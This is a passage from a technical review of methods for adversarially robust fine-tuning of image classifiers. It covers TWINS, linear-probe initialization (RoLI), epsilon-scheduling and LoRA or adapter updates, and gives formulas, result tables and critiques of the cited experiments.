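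Each image goes through only one branch for the weight update, so a training step takes about 11 passes per image, the same as ordinary fine-tuning with PGD-10. Tuning can take more compute, since a full search over the values that Liu and colleagues list for the learning rate, weight decay and λ would take 120 training runs, compared with 20 for the baseline, which has no λ. But the exact value of λ seems to matter little, since robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 48.5% and 49.8% for λ from 0.1 to 3. At λ = 10, accuracy was only 10% (chance level), so too much weight on the frozen branch seems to bring back the convergence problem.

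In an optional one-epoch warmup before fine-tuning, the network's weights stay fixed while its running statistics adapt to adversarial examples made from the new images. The idea comes from *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016), which adapts a network to a new kind of image by replacing its statistics. After the warmup, the Frozen Net holds statistics that the pretrained weights produce on the new dataset, instead of the pretraining statistics.

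### Why fixed statistics change the gradient

Liu and colleagues argue that the frozen branch also improves the optimisation itself. Consider the weights *w* that produce one channel just before a batch-normalization layer. If every weight doubles, the activations double, but so do the batch's mean and standard deviation, and the normalised output stays the same. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the length of *w*. For any positive number *c*,

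$$L(c\,w)=L(w)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to *w* gives *c*∇*L*(*cw*) = ∇*L*(*w*). If *u* is the vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as *w*, it follows that

$$\|\nabla L(w)\|=\frac{\|\nabla L(u)\|}{\|w\|}$$

Halving the weights doubles the gradient, even though the network's outputs don't change. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training, so the gradients grow even though the optimiser hasn't found a steeper direction. Their random variation from batch to batch also grows.

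In the Frozen Net, the statistics are constants. The normalised output for an input *h* is (*w* · *h* − μ<sub>pre</sub>)/σ<sub>pre</sub>, and its contribution to the gradient is

$$\nabla_w L=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{h}}\cdot\frac{h}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}$$

where *h̃* is the normalised output. The length of *w* has dropped out as a divisor. It can still affect the gradient indirectly, because larger weights now change the output and therefore the loss, but shrinking the weights no longer enlarges the gradient automatically. TWINS adds this gradient to the ordinary one from the Adaptive Net.

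Liu and colleagues found that gradients were much larger with TWINS than with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256. Relative to their size, the gradients varied about as much with TWINS on CIFAR-10 and less on the other two datasets. The weights also moved away from their pretrained values faster, which is surprising for a method meant to preserve what the backbone has learned. The tuned learning rate on CIFAR-10 was three times as high for TWINS, which may explain some of the difference there, but the rates were equal on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256.

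### Results on five datasets

The main experiments fine-tune the ResNet-50 for 60 epochs with PGD-10 at 8/255. CUB-200 covers 200 bird species, and Stanford Dogs covers 120 breeds. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Adversarial fine-tuning | TWINS | TWINS with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77% / 48.46% | 91.24% / 49.81% | 91.95% / 49.02% |
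| CIFAR-100 | 69.48% / 23.47% | 70.72% / 26.73% | 72.12% / 25.72% |
| Caltech-256 | 75.90% / 43.85% | 76.86% / 43.69% | 77.35% / 43.92% |
| CUB-200 | 65.74% / 22.82% | 68.09% / 22.33% | 67.64% / 23.58% |
| Stanford Dogs | 60.09% / 12.30% | 64.98% / 14.37% | 66.12% / 13.80% |

Without the warmup, TWINS raised average clean accuracy by 2.18 points and average robust accuracy by 1.21. Clean accuracy rose on every dataset, but robust accuracy fell slightly on Caltech-256 and CUB-200. Combining TWINS with TRADES instead of standard adversarial training gave smaller average gains, 1.46 points in clean accuracy and 0.69 in robust accuracy, and lowered robust accuracy on Caltech-256 by 1.62 points.

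The gain in robustness is less certain than these averages suggest. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment twice and reported the more robust run. In their averages over three runs of each method, the mean gain in robust accuracy is only about 0.5 points, while the mean gain in clean accuracy rises to 2.7 points. On CUB-200, robust accuracy falls by 1.36 points, more than three times the standard deviation of either method.

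Much of the largest gain in robust accuracy in the table, 3.26 points on CIFAR-100, comes from a weak baseline. When Liu and colleagues increased the baseline's weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001, its robust accuracy rose from 23.47% to 26.69%, almost matching TWINS. Its clean accuracy was still nearly 3 points below that of TWINS.

In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) reran TWINS with a TRADES-style loss on six datasets as a baseline for their own method. With a robust ResNet-50, TWINS raised AutoAttack accuracy on all six, by 0.5 points on average, and clean accuracy by 2.3 points. The two groups' results agree fairly well. TWINS reliably improves clean accuracy with almost no extra training overhead, and on average it adds a little robustness.

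The choice of backbone matters more. When Liu and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the three datasets of larger photographs, starting from the robust backbone rather than a standard one raised accuracy under PGD-10 by 6 to 9 points and clean accuracy by 11 to 18 points.

### Preserved robustness or better optimisation

Liu and colleagues credit TWINS with both preserving robustness from pretraining and improving the training process. To test the role of the pretraining statistics, they replaced the Frozen Net's means with 0 and its standard deviations with 1. Clean and robust accuracy both fell compared with normal TWINS, so they conclude that the pretraining statistics contain essential information about robustness. This version still beat ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on some datasets, in clean accuracy or robustness, so part of the benefit must come from something other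 than these statistics.

The test probably overstates the value of the old statistics. Setting the means to 0 and the standard deviations to 1 gives activations the wrong scale in every layer, so the frozen branch no longer computes the pretrained function. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that statistics that don't fit the network can destroy robustness, whether or not the correct ones contain any special information.

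The warmup is a fairer comparison because it replaces the pretraining statistics with others that fit the same weights. Averaged over the five datasets, TWINS gained 1.03 points of robust accuracy with warmup and 1.21 without it. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on ImageNet statistics in particular, though the difference is too small and the runs too few to be sure.

Much of the measured gain from TWINS comes from reducing robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in adversarial training while the network keeps improving on its training images. On CIFAR-100, ordinary adversarial fine-tuning peaked at 31.38% accuracy under PGD-10 and ended at 28.52%, while TWINS peaked at 31.60% and ended at 31.08%. Across the five datasets, TWINS led by an average of 1.8 points at the end of training but only 0.6 points at each method's best epoch. A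 developer could get much of the benefit by attacking held-out images during training and keeping the best checkpoint, though this requires running extra attacks. Xu and colleagues chose checkpoints this way, which may be why they found such small gains in robustness.

TWINS also improved a standard ResNet-18, which has no robustness to preserve. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 13.33% to 26.24% and clean accuracy from 30.62% to 57.16%. With robust versions of the same network, the gain in robust accuracy was at most 1.4 points. Better optimisation is the obvious explanation for the large gain, and Xu and colleagues suggest that TWINS partly eases a conflict between the gradients for clean and attacked images. But the baseline may have had unsuitable settings, since a clean accuracy of 30.62% is very low for this task. On a dataset of textures, TWINS improved the standard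 network's robust accuracy by only 1.5 points.

The evidence for better optimisation is therefore stronger than the evidence for preserved statistics. A direct test would compare pretraining statistics with recomputed ones over many runs, selecting every checkpoint the same way.

### Transformers and layer normalization

ViT and Swin transformers use layer normalization instead. The formula is the same as for batch normalization, but μ and σ come from the features of a single position in a single image, so there are no running statistics to store. Some newer convolutional networks use it too, including the ConvNeXt that did best among the 40 backbones in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*.

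A frozen transformer has no running statistics, so it computes the same function after fine-tuning as before. Its normalization works the same way in training and test mode, and developers don't need to decide whether to keep old statistics. The half of Chen and colleagues' four-way test that concerns this decision does not apply to transformers.

Fine-tuning still changes the affine parameters. Tan, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification*, argue that the size of this change roughly tracks how much the new images differ from the pretraining images. When they had few training images from an unfamiliar domain, increasing the learned scale γ further after training often improved accuracy. They measured only clean accuracy, and a larger γ would also amplify any shift that an attack causes.

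Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, 2022) found that γ and β can determine whether a network is robust even when its normalization layers store no statistics. They trained networks on clean and adversarial ImageNet images together. A ResNet-50 with layer normalization lost almost all its robustness by the end of training when both kinds of image shared the same γ and β, but kept it when each kind had its own. A ViT-B/16 behaved similarly. These networks were trained from scratch, so the result doesn't show that freezing γ and β protects a robust transformer during fine-tuning, but it is a reason to test this. Chen and colleagues tested only convolutional networks.

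TWINS is harder to apply to transformers, which have no pretraining statistics to put in the frozen branch. A developer could measure average values by running images through the backbone, but normalizing with them would change the pretrained function from the start. Liu and colleagues leave the extension to future work and expect their argument about gradients to hold for layer normalization too. That argument is exact only where the normalization directly follows the weights. In most vision transformers, layer normalization comes before each block of weights, and the block's output is then added to its input, so doubling those weights changes what the network computes.

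## Training the new classifier first and scheduling the attack

The new head can damage a robust backbone whatever normalization the network uses. Its weights start out random, so the first steps of full fine-tuning adjust the backbone to suit a head that has not yet learned the task. A developer can avoid this by training the head first with the backbone frozen. If the backbone isn't robust, training against full-strength attacks from the first epoch can also keep the network from learning the task at all, and raising the attack strength gradually helps.

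### How a random head distorts the features

During fine-tuning, the backbone receives its gradient through the head. Let *g* be an image's features, *W* the head's weights, *p* the predicted class probabilities, and *e*<sub>*y*</sub> a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_g L = W^{\top}(p-e_y)$$

The difference *p* − *e*<sub>*y*</sub> is the prediction error, which is large at first because an untrained head's predictions are near chance. Multiplying this error by the transpose of *W* gives the direction in which the features move. If the head is random, gradient descent moves the features of cat images towards the random weights in the "cat" row. By the time the head has learned something useful, the backbone has already changed.

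Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, call this damage feature distortion. Their argument works even in a two-layer network with two inputs, one feature and one output:

$$f(x)=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$$

Here *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> are the backbone and *v* is the head. Suppose the correct output is 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub> and pretraining has set *b*<sub>1</sub> = *b*<sub>2</sub> = 1. These features are perfect, so setting *v* = 2 is enough to produce the correct output. But suppose every training input has *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0, for example the input (1, 0) with the target 2.

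Linear probing finds *v* = 2, which is correct for all inputs. Full fine-tuning from *v* = 0 changes *v* and *b*<sub>1</sub> together but not *b*<sub>2</sub>, because the gradient for *b*<sub>2</sub> is proportional to *x*<sub>2</sub>. With very small steps, *b*<sub>1</sub>² − *v*² keeps its starting value of 1. Training stops when *v* times *b*<sub>1</sub> reaches 2, at *b*<sub>1</sub> ≈ 1.60 and *v* ≈ 1.25. The network is then right on every training input, but for the input (0, 1) it returns 1.25 instead of 2. If fine-tuning starts from the linear-probed head, the error is already zero, so the backbone doesn't change.

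Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. When the pretrained features are good and the head starts out random or at zero, the error on inputs outside the training directions stays above a fixed bound throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't help. The bound is higher when the starting head is further from the ideal one. They therefore recommend linear probing before full fine-tuning.

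They tested this on deep networks with ten distribution shifts, such as training on satellite images of North America and testing on Africa and Europe. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on images like those in training and 59.3% on shifted ones, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. The two-step method beat both, with 85.7% and 68.9%. On one dataset of animals, it moved the features less than a tenth as far as full fine-tuning did.

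This argument concerns distribution shift and does not necessarily extend to adversarial attacks. In the two-input example, distortion made the network wrong on unfamiliar inputs but not more sensitive to small changes. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can move the linear-probed network's output by 0.4, but the distorted network's output by only about 0.33. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* evaluates the two-step method on more than distribution shift and adds a second explanation, that networks tend to rely on the simplest features that fit the data.

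Training the head first also isn't enough to protect a robust backbone during clean fine-tuning. Shafahi and colleagues did this as a warm start, but with a negligible feature penalty the network still ended at 0.61% robust accuracy.

### Robust linear initialization

Hua and colleagues therefore use adversarial examples in both steps. Their method, robust linear initialization (RoLI), works as follows:

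1. Freeze the robust backbone and train a new head on adversarial examples from the downstream task.
2. Unfreeze the backbone, or add a small set of trainable parameters to it, and continue adversarial fine-tuning from that head.

If the second step adds new modules, they must not change the network's output at the start. Hua and colleagues initialize these modules to zero, so the network first computes what the linear probe did. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix, so only one of the two has to be zero. If both are zero, their gradients are also zero and neither matrix can change. The paper describes zeroing both, but its LoRA networks on CIFAR-10 ended far more robust than the linearly probed ones, so the matrices evidently trained.

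The main experiments fine-tune a Swin-B transformer, adversarially pretrained at 4/255, using PGD-7 at 8/255. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on clean images, under PGD-10 at 8/255, and under AutoAttack. AutoAttack uses 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets but 4/255 on the others, so accuracy on the others is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-10.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning, random head | Adversarial linear probing | RoLI, then full fine-tuning |
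|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02 / 59.12 / 54.9 | 84.16 / 37.30 / 26.6 | 94.18 / 60.85 / 56.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36 / 35.62 / 31.8 | 67.65 / 25.46 / 18.4 | 76.25 / 37.38 / 32.7 |
| Caltech-256 | 77.35 / 49.13 / 62.6 | 81.79 / 54.47 / 65.7 | 83.78 / 55.42 / 70.4 |
| CUB-200 | 70.83 / 31.55 / 49.7 | 69.88 / 24.56 / 40.4 | 74.28 / 32.03 / 52.1 |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.85 / 24.79 / 42.5 | 91.55 / 45.45 / 73.5 | 91.55 / 45.57 / 73.5 |
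| Average | 76.28 / 40.04 / 48.3 | 79.01 / 37.45 / 44.9 | 84.01 / 46.25 / 57.0 |

RoLI raised clean and robust accuracy on all five datasets compared with a random head. The average gains were 7.7 points in clean accuracy, 6.2 under PGD-10 and 8.7 under AutoAttack. When the second step trained only a few parameters, the gains were smaller and RoLI sometimes lowered robustness.

Stanford Dogs accounts for about two thirds of the average gain in both clean and PGD-10 accuracy. Without it, the average gains fall to 3.2 points in clean accuracy, 2.6 under PGD-10 and 3.1 under AutoAttack. These gains are still worthwhile, but on CUB-200 the PGD-10 gain was only half a point.

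### Why the second step seems to do nothing on Stanford Dogs

On Stanford Dogs, RoLI's final scores are almost the same as those of linear probing alone. Clean accuracy is identical, as is AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 and at 8/255 (30.9% at the latter), and PGD-10 accuracy differs by 0.12 points. Two networks with substantially different weights would be unlikely to agree so closely on four measures.

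The early-stopping rule probably explains the match. Hua and colleagues keep the epoch that performs best on held-out validation images. Their second step on this dataset also used a very small learning rate, a tenth of the rate for full fine-tuning with a random head. If further training only made the network worse, they would have kept a checkpoint near the start, when the weights had barely changed. They don't report which epoch was selected, so this is an inference.

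In an independent test, Zhao and Bagchi ran RoLI on Stanford Dogs with the same type of robust Swin backbone, using the same perturbation budget for training and testing. At 4/255, linear probing alone reached 91.47% clean accuracy and 68.96% robust accuracy under PGD-10. Adding full fine-tuning lowered these to 89.39% and 64.64%. At 8/255, adding full fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 34.15% to 36.56% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.02% to 86.15%.

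The drastic improvement claimed for RoLI is relative to full fine-tuning from a random head, which reached only 39.28% robust accuracy at 4/255. Most of that improvement comes from the first step, training the robust head. A developer should therefore attack the model on validation images after that step, before running the second, and keep it as a candidate checkpoint.

Stanford Dogs is also an unusually easy transfer for a frozen backbone, because its photographs come from ImageNet. The backbone has already had adversarial training on these breeds, so its features needed little change, and full fine-tuning with a random head disrupts them. On CIFAR-10, whose images look less like ImageNet's, the second step raised robust accuracy by more than 23 points.

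### Predicting when linear probing will do well

Hua and colleagues looked for a way to tell in advance which kind of dataset a developer has. They compared linear probing (LP) with full fine-tuning (FT) twice, by clean accuracy after clean training and by robust accuracy after adversarial training:

$$a=\frac{\text{acc}(\text{LP}_{\text{clean}})-\text{acc}(\text{FT}_{\text{clean}})}{\text{acc}(\text{FT}_{\text{clean}})},\qquad r=\frac{\text{rob}(\text{LP}_{\text{adv}})-\text{rob}(\text{FT}_{\text{adv}})}{\text{rob}(\text{FT}_{\text{adv}})}$$

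They call *a* the transferred accuracy and *r* the transferred robustness. A positive *r* means adversarial linear probing is more robust than adversarial full fine-tuning. Across 51 models and five datasets, the correlation between *a* and *r* was 0.896. The values below follow from their results for individual networks.

| Network and dataset | Transferred accuracy, *a* | Transferred robustness, *r* |
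|---|---|---|
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | −8.4% | −36.9% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | −8.2% | −30.6% |
| Swin, Caltech-256 | −3.3% | +10.9% |
| ViT, Caltech-256 | +3.5% | +31.5% |

When clean linear probing performs nearly as well as clean full fine-tuning, the frozen features already suit the task, and adversarial linear probing can keep their robustness. This comparison requires only clean training. In Zhao and Bagchi's timings for a Swin on Caltech-256, the two clean runs take about 3 hours, while the two adversarial runs take more than 25.

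The correlation is less precise than it looks because the plotted points are not independent. Hua and colleagues paired every linear-probing run with every full fine-tuning run on the same dataset, so 11 pairs of settings on CIFAR-10 produced 30 points. Poor settings can also lower clean and robust accuracy together, which would create a correlation within a dataset even if the match between features and task had no effect. With only five datasets, the result is a useful rule of thumb but doesn't establish a reliable cut-off.

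### Cheaper ways to train the head

RoLI is slow because it runs adversarial training twice, and freezing the backbone in the first step saves little time. RoLI with PGD-7 took Zhao and Bagchi 749 minutes on Stanford Dogs, about twice the 380 minutes they averaged for a single round of adversarial fine-tuning.

One alternative is to train the first head on clean images, then fine-tune adversarially as before. Hua and colleagues call this standard linear initialization. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, both measured after full fine-tuning.

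| Starting head | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.02% / 59.12% | 77.35% / 49.13% |
| Clean linear probing | 93.34% / 59.34% | 83.23% / 52.85% |
| Adversarial linear probing (RoLI) | 94.18% / 60.85% | 83.78% / 55.42% |

On Caltech-256, the clean head gave most of RoLI's gain in clean accuracy and more than half of its gain in robustness. On CIFAR-10, it did little better than a random head. Hua and colleagues report that the clean head was on average 2.48 points less robust than RoLI over three datasets.

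Zhao and Bagchi found on Caltech-256 that training a clean head first adds about 5% to the time for adversarial full fine-tuning, while training RoLI's adversarial head adds nearly 90%.

Logistic regression on stored features also takes little compute. It trains the same kind of linear head with a standard solver instead of the network's own training loop. On Stanford Dogs, before any adversarial fine-tuning, the head from logistic regression reached 92.08% clean accuracy and the one from clean linear probing 92.75%, compared with 91.55% for the adversarial head. Their disadvantage is lower robustness. Hua and colleagues compared speed and robustness on the same dataset and found that both heads improved on a random head with little extra time, while RoLI was the most robust and the slowest.

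A developer can instead keep both adversarial steps and weaken the attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε, so each training update needs two passes instead of the eight that PGD-7 needs. Zhao and Bagchi used FGSM in both steps of RoLI, which cut training time on Stanford Dogs from 749 to 182 minutes, less than half the time of a single PGD-7 run. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 0.08 points at 4/255 and 1.22 points at 8/255.

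Training from scratch with FGSM risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks while still resisting FGSM. Zhao and Bagchi saw no such collapse at 4/255 or 8/255 when they started from a robust backbone. On Caltech-256, full fine-tuning collapsed at 16/255, while linear probing stayed stable up to 32/255.

The simplest option may be a higher learning rate for the head. Hua and colleagues used one rate for the whole network in full fine-tuning, and their search selected 0.0005 on every dataset. For linear probing, the best rates were between 0.05 and 1, at least 100 times higher. In the random-head baseline, the head therefore learned slowly while the backbone was changing. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* gives the head and backbone separate learning rates, which could reduce this problem without a separate training stage. It doesn't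 compare the two arrangements, so it's unknown how much of RoLI's advantage would remain.

### Raising the attack strength gradually

RoLI depends on a robust backbone. When Hua and colleagues tried adversarial linear probing on standard backbones, robust accuracy stayed below 5% on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256. A classifier head can't make fragile features stable, so a standard backbone has to be updated too, and a different schedule works better for that.

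Ngnawé and colleagues found that full-strength attacks delay learning in standard backbones. In clean fine-tuning, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. In 50-epoch runs with attacks of 4/255, it began rising around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on a dataset of cars, and after epoch 30 on a dataset of aircraft. Final accuracy was lower when the delay was longer.

Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, begins with clean images and then raises the training budget to its target ε<sub>*g*</sub>:

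$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[4pt] \varepsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

They set *T*<sub>1</sub> = 12 and *T*<sub>2</sub> = 37. With a target of 8/255, the budget is zero until epoch 12, reaches 3.2/255 at epoch 22, and stays at 8/255 from epoch 37. This schedule lets the network learn the classes first, then makes it robust without a sudden jump in difficulty. If the code skips the attack while the budget is zero, 50 epochs with seven attack steps take about 316 passes per image instead of 400.

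The table averages results over six standard backbones. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under a 10-step Auto-PGD attack.

| Dataset | 4/255, fixed | 4/255, scheduled | 8/255, fixed | 8/255, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.37% / 3.47% | 69.23% / 29.82% | 2.58% / 1.77% | 64.83% / 20.52% |
| Caltech-256 | 65.42% / 43.00% | 81.02% / 48.93% | 50.37% / 25.67% | 75.48% / 33.55% |
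| Cars | 25.73% / 14.22% | 82.43% / 45.33% | 4.65% / 2.50% | 77.25% / 28.45% |
| CUB-200 | 47.24% / 23.56% | 77.39% / 34.60% | 19.45% / 5.26% | 70.16% / 17.44% |
| Stanford Dogs | 46.00% / 18.82% | 70.82% / 21.50% | 19.95% / 5.66% | 59.02% / 8.59% |

Scheduling the attack raised clean accuracy and expected robustness (the average accuracy over all budgets up to the target) in all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset. However, the fixed attack gave higher robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 in nine of them. The results held under AutoAttack for a Swin transformer on the aircraft and cars datasets, where the scheduled networks' robust accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points.

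Raising the attack budget gradually matters more than starting with clean images. With a Swin on the car dataset, switching straight from clean images to attacks of 4/255 at epoch 12 left clean accuracy at 1.90%. Raising the budget steadily over all 50 epochs without a clean phase gave 82.30% clean and 40.30% robust accuracy, close to the standard schedule's 84.70% and 43.20%. Reaching the full budget by epoch 30 instead of 37 gave 83.00% clean and 47.30% robust accuracy, so the default settings are not the best for every task.

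### Scheduling with a robust backbone

Ngnawé and colleagues also tested the schedule on four robust backbones, with less favourable results. The table shows results for the ConvNeXt networks at 4/255, again with clean accuracy first.

| Dataset | Standard, fixed | Standard, scheduled | Robust, fixed | Robust, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.60% / 4.50% | 78.40% / 38.00% | 78.30% / 62.00% | 80.20% / 49.70% |
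| Caltech-256 | 83.27% / 61.54% | 89.41% / 61.45% | 85.20% / 67.11% | 87.92% / 66.89% |
| Cars | 69.60% / 43.20% | 88.90% / 57.70% | 86.10% / 68.40% | 88.40% / 63.90% |

With the robust backbone, scheduling added 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy. It left robust accuracy almost unchanged on Caltech-256 but lowered it by 4.5 points on cars and 12.3 on aircraft. Expected robustness improved in many cases, but on aircraft at 8/255 it fell from 62.22% to 57.07%.

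The clean phase is a likely cause. The schedule's first 12 epochs are clean full fine-tuning, which can erase inherited robustness. Hua and colleagues found that a robust Swin kept less than 1% robust accuracy at 8/255 after clean full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 or Caltech-256. Robustness then has to be rebuilt in the later epochs, whereas a fixed attack might have preserved it.

Scheduling the attack narrows the gap between standard and robust backbones but does not close it. On aircraft, a standard ConvNeXt fine-tuned with a scheduled attack matched the clean accuracy of a robust ConvNeXt fine-tuned with a fixed attack, but its robust accuracy was 24 points lower. A developer who can obtain a robust backbone should usually keep the attack fixed, unless clean accuracy matters more. Starting the schedule at the perturbation budget used in pretraining, instead of at zero, might avoid the loss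 of robustness, but every schedule in these experiments began with clean images or very weak attacks.

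## Adapters, LoRA and other small parameter updates

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a compromise between full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in a robust backbone, and linear probing, which leaves the features unchanged even if they don't suit the new task. The developer freezes the backbone and trains a small set of parameters spread through its layers, usually a few per cent of the network or less. These methods became popular because they save memory and storage. They might also protect robustness, since nearly all the weights keep their values from adversarial training.

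### What each method trains

Most of these methods are designed for transformers, which represent each patch of an image as a vector called a token. Each transformer block has two main parts. Attention mixes information between tokens, using four weight matrices called the query, key, value and output projections. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. ViT-B has 12 blocks, and each token is a vector of 768 numbers.

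LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a trainable term to a frozen weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub>:

$$h = W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

The matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> is *d* × *k*, *B* is *d* × *r*, and *A* is *r* × *k*. The rank *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*, and α is a fixed scaling constant. *A* usually starts with random values and *B* with zeros, so the network initially computes the same function as the backbone (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025, *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*).

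One projection in ViT-B is a 768×768 matrix with 589,824 weights. With a rank of 16, *A* and *B* have 12,288 weights each, or 24,576 together, which is 4.2% as many. Hua and colleagues use this rank and apply LoRA only to the query and value projections. Over all 12 blocks, that trains 589,824 parameters, about 0.7% of the network. (AutoLoRa also contains a LoRA branch, but uses it to separate the clean and adversarial objectives.)

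Hua and colleagues compare LoRA with three other small updates:

- An adapter is a small network placed after the feed-forward part of each block. It reduces each token from 768 numbers to 96, applies a non-linear function, expands the result back to 768 and adds it to the original token.
- Bias tuning trains only the constants that layers add to their outputs.
- Visual prompt tuning adds ten trainable tokens to the input of every block, where attention can mix them with the image tokens.

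All four also train a new head. With these settings, the number of parameters trained in one ViT-B block is roughly as follows.

| Method | Trained parameters per block | Share of the block |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7,100,000 | 100% |
| Adapter | 148,000 | 2.1% |
| LoRA | 49,000 | 0.7% |
| Bias tuning | 8,000 | 0.1% |
| Visual prompts | 7,700 | 0.1% |

### Frozen weights don't guarantee frozen features

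The features depend on everything the image passes through, including the new parameters. Suppose an attack changes the input of one layer by δ. With LoRA, the layer's output changes by

$$\Big(W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\Big)\delta$$

A LoRA update of rank 16 can respond to at most 16 independent directions out of 768. The rank doesn't limit how strong that response is, and an attacker needs only one direction. If *W*<sub>0</sub> preserves the length of an input shift of 0.1 and the LoRA term multiplies it by 5, their combined output can shift by 0.6.

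Bias tuning has a less direct effect. Adding a constant *b* to a layer's output moves the clean and attacked outputs equally:

$$\big(W(x+\delta)+b\big)-\big(Wx+b\big)=W\delta$$

The bias cancels out, so it doesn't change how much its own layer amplifies an attack, but it shifts the values that enter the next non-linear function, which can make later layers more or less sensitive.

Visual prompts change how attention mixes the image tokens. Hua and colleagues point out that even all-zero prompts alter the output, because they still receive some attention weight. Hua and colleagues therefore couldn't start prompt tuning from the exact function of a linear probe, which RoLI requires.

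### Inherited and acquired robustness

Hua and colleagues compared clean and adversarial fine-tuning to measure how much robustness each method preserves in a robust Swin. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Caltech-256, clean training | Caltech-256, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.92% | 59.12% | 0.16% | 49.13% |
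| Adapter | 4.26% | 55.70% | 3.90% | 52.73% |
| LoRA | 13.51% | 56.88% | 1.49% | 50.25% |
| Bias tuning | 7.06% | 56.94% | 0.79% | 52.43% |
| Visual prompts | 14.62% | 57.38% | 11.50% | 53.07% |
| Linear probing | 21.91% | 37.30% | 47.10% | 54.47% |

After clean training on Caltech-256, linear probing kept 47.10% robust accuracy and LoRA kept only 1.49%, even though LoRA trained a number of parameters equal to only about 1% of the backbone's. Clean accuracy was between 85% and 89% for every method, so the methods differed almost entirely in robustness. LoRA kept somewhat more robust accuracy on a robust ViT. It retained 21.58% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than linear probing, but 6.49% on Caltech-256, where linear probing retained 32.72%.

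On Caltech-256, acquired robustness (the gap between the two runs) made up 99% of final robustness for full fine-tuning, 97% for LoRA, 78% for visual prompts and 13% for linear probing. By this measure, LoRA and visual prompts resemble full fine-tuning more than linear probing.

On Stanford Dogs, linear probing was more robust than adapters under AutoAttack at the pretraining budget of 4/255 (73.5% compared with 68.5%), but adapters were more robust at 8/255 (36.3% compared with 30.9%). These results support the view that linear probing relies on the backbone's existing robustness, while adapters can learn some resistance to the larger attack.

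Despite the high acquired share, much of the robustness LoRA acquired on Caltech-256 seems to depend on features already in the robust backbone. Adversarial training on Caltech-256 accounted for 97% of LoRA's robustness when it started from that backbone, but when Hua and colleagues started from a standard backbone, robust accuracy was 0.28%.

### Small updates usually need a robust backbone

The next table compares adversarial fine-tuning starting from a robust Swin and from a standard Swin. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255.

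| Method | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, standard | Caltech-256, robust | Caltech-256, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 93.02% / 59.12% | 87.54% / 51.79% | 77.35% / 49.13% | 62.71% / 34.77% |
| Adapter | 90.23% / 55.70% | 70.32% / 32.83% | 80.24% / 52.73% | 41.48% / 10.27% |
| LoRA | 90.02% / 56.88% | 80.55% / 47.67% | 77.02% / 50.25% | 0.29% / 0.28% |
| Bias tuning | 90.25% / 56.94% | 62.25% / 35.02% | 79.50% / 52.43% | 1.44% / 1.44% |
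| Visual prompts | 90.24% / 57.38% | 66.90% / 35.12% | 79.74% / 53.07% | 45.22% / 18.36% |

Full fine-tuning lost 7 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14 on Caltech-256 when it started from the standard backbone instead of the robust one. The small updates lost 9 to 23 points on CIFAR-10 and 35 to 51 on Caltech-256. They probably lost more because a standard backbone has fragile features throughout, and a small update can't repair them all. With a robust backbone, the update mainly has to adapt features that are already fairly stable.

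Some of these results also reflect failed training. LoRA's clean accuracy of 0.29% on Caltech-256 is about what random guessing would give, yet LoRA worked fairly well with the same standard backbone on CIFAR-10.

*DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) reports similar collapses and a way to avoid them. Umrajkar used LoRA to fine-tune CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on a few images per class. After fine-tuning with ordinary PGD attacks, a ViT-B/16 version had 4.80% clean accuracy on a dataset of cats and dogs and 1.14% on a dataset of human actions.

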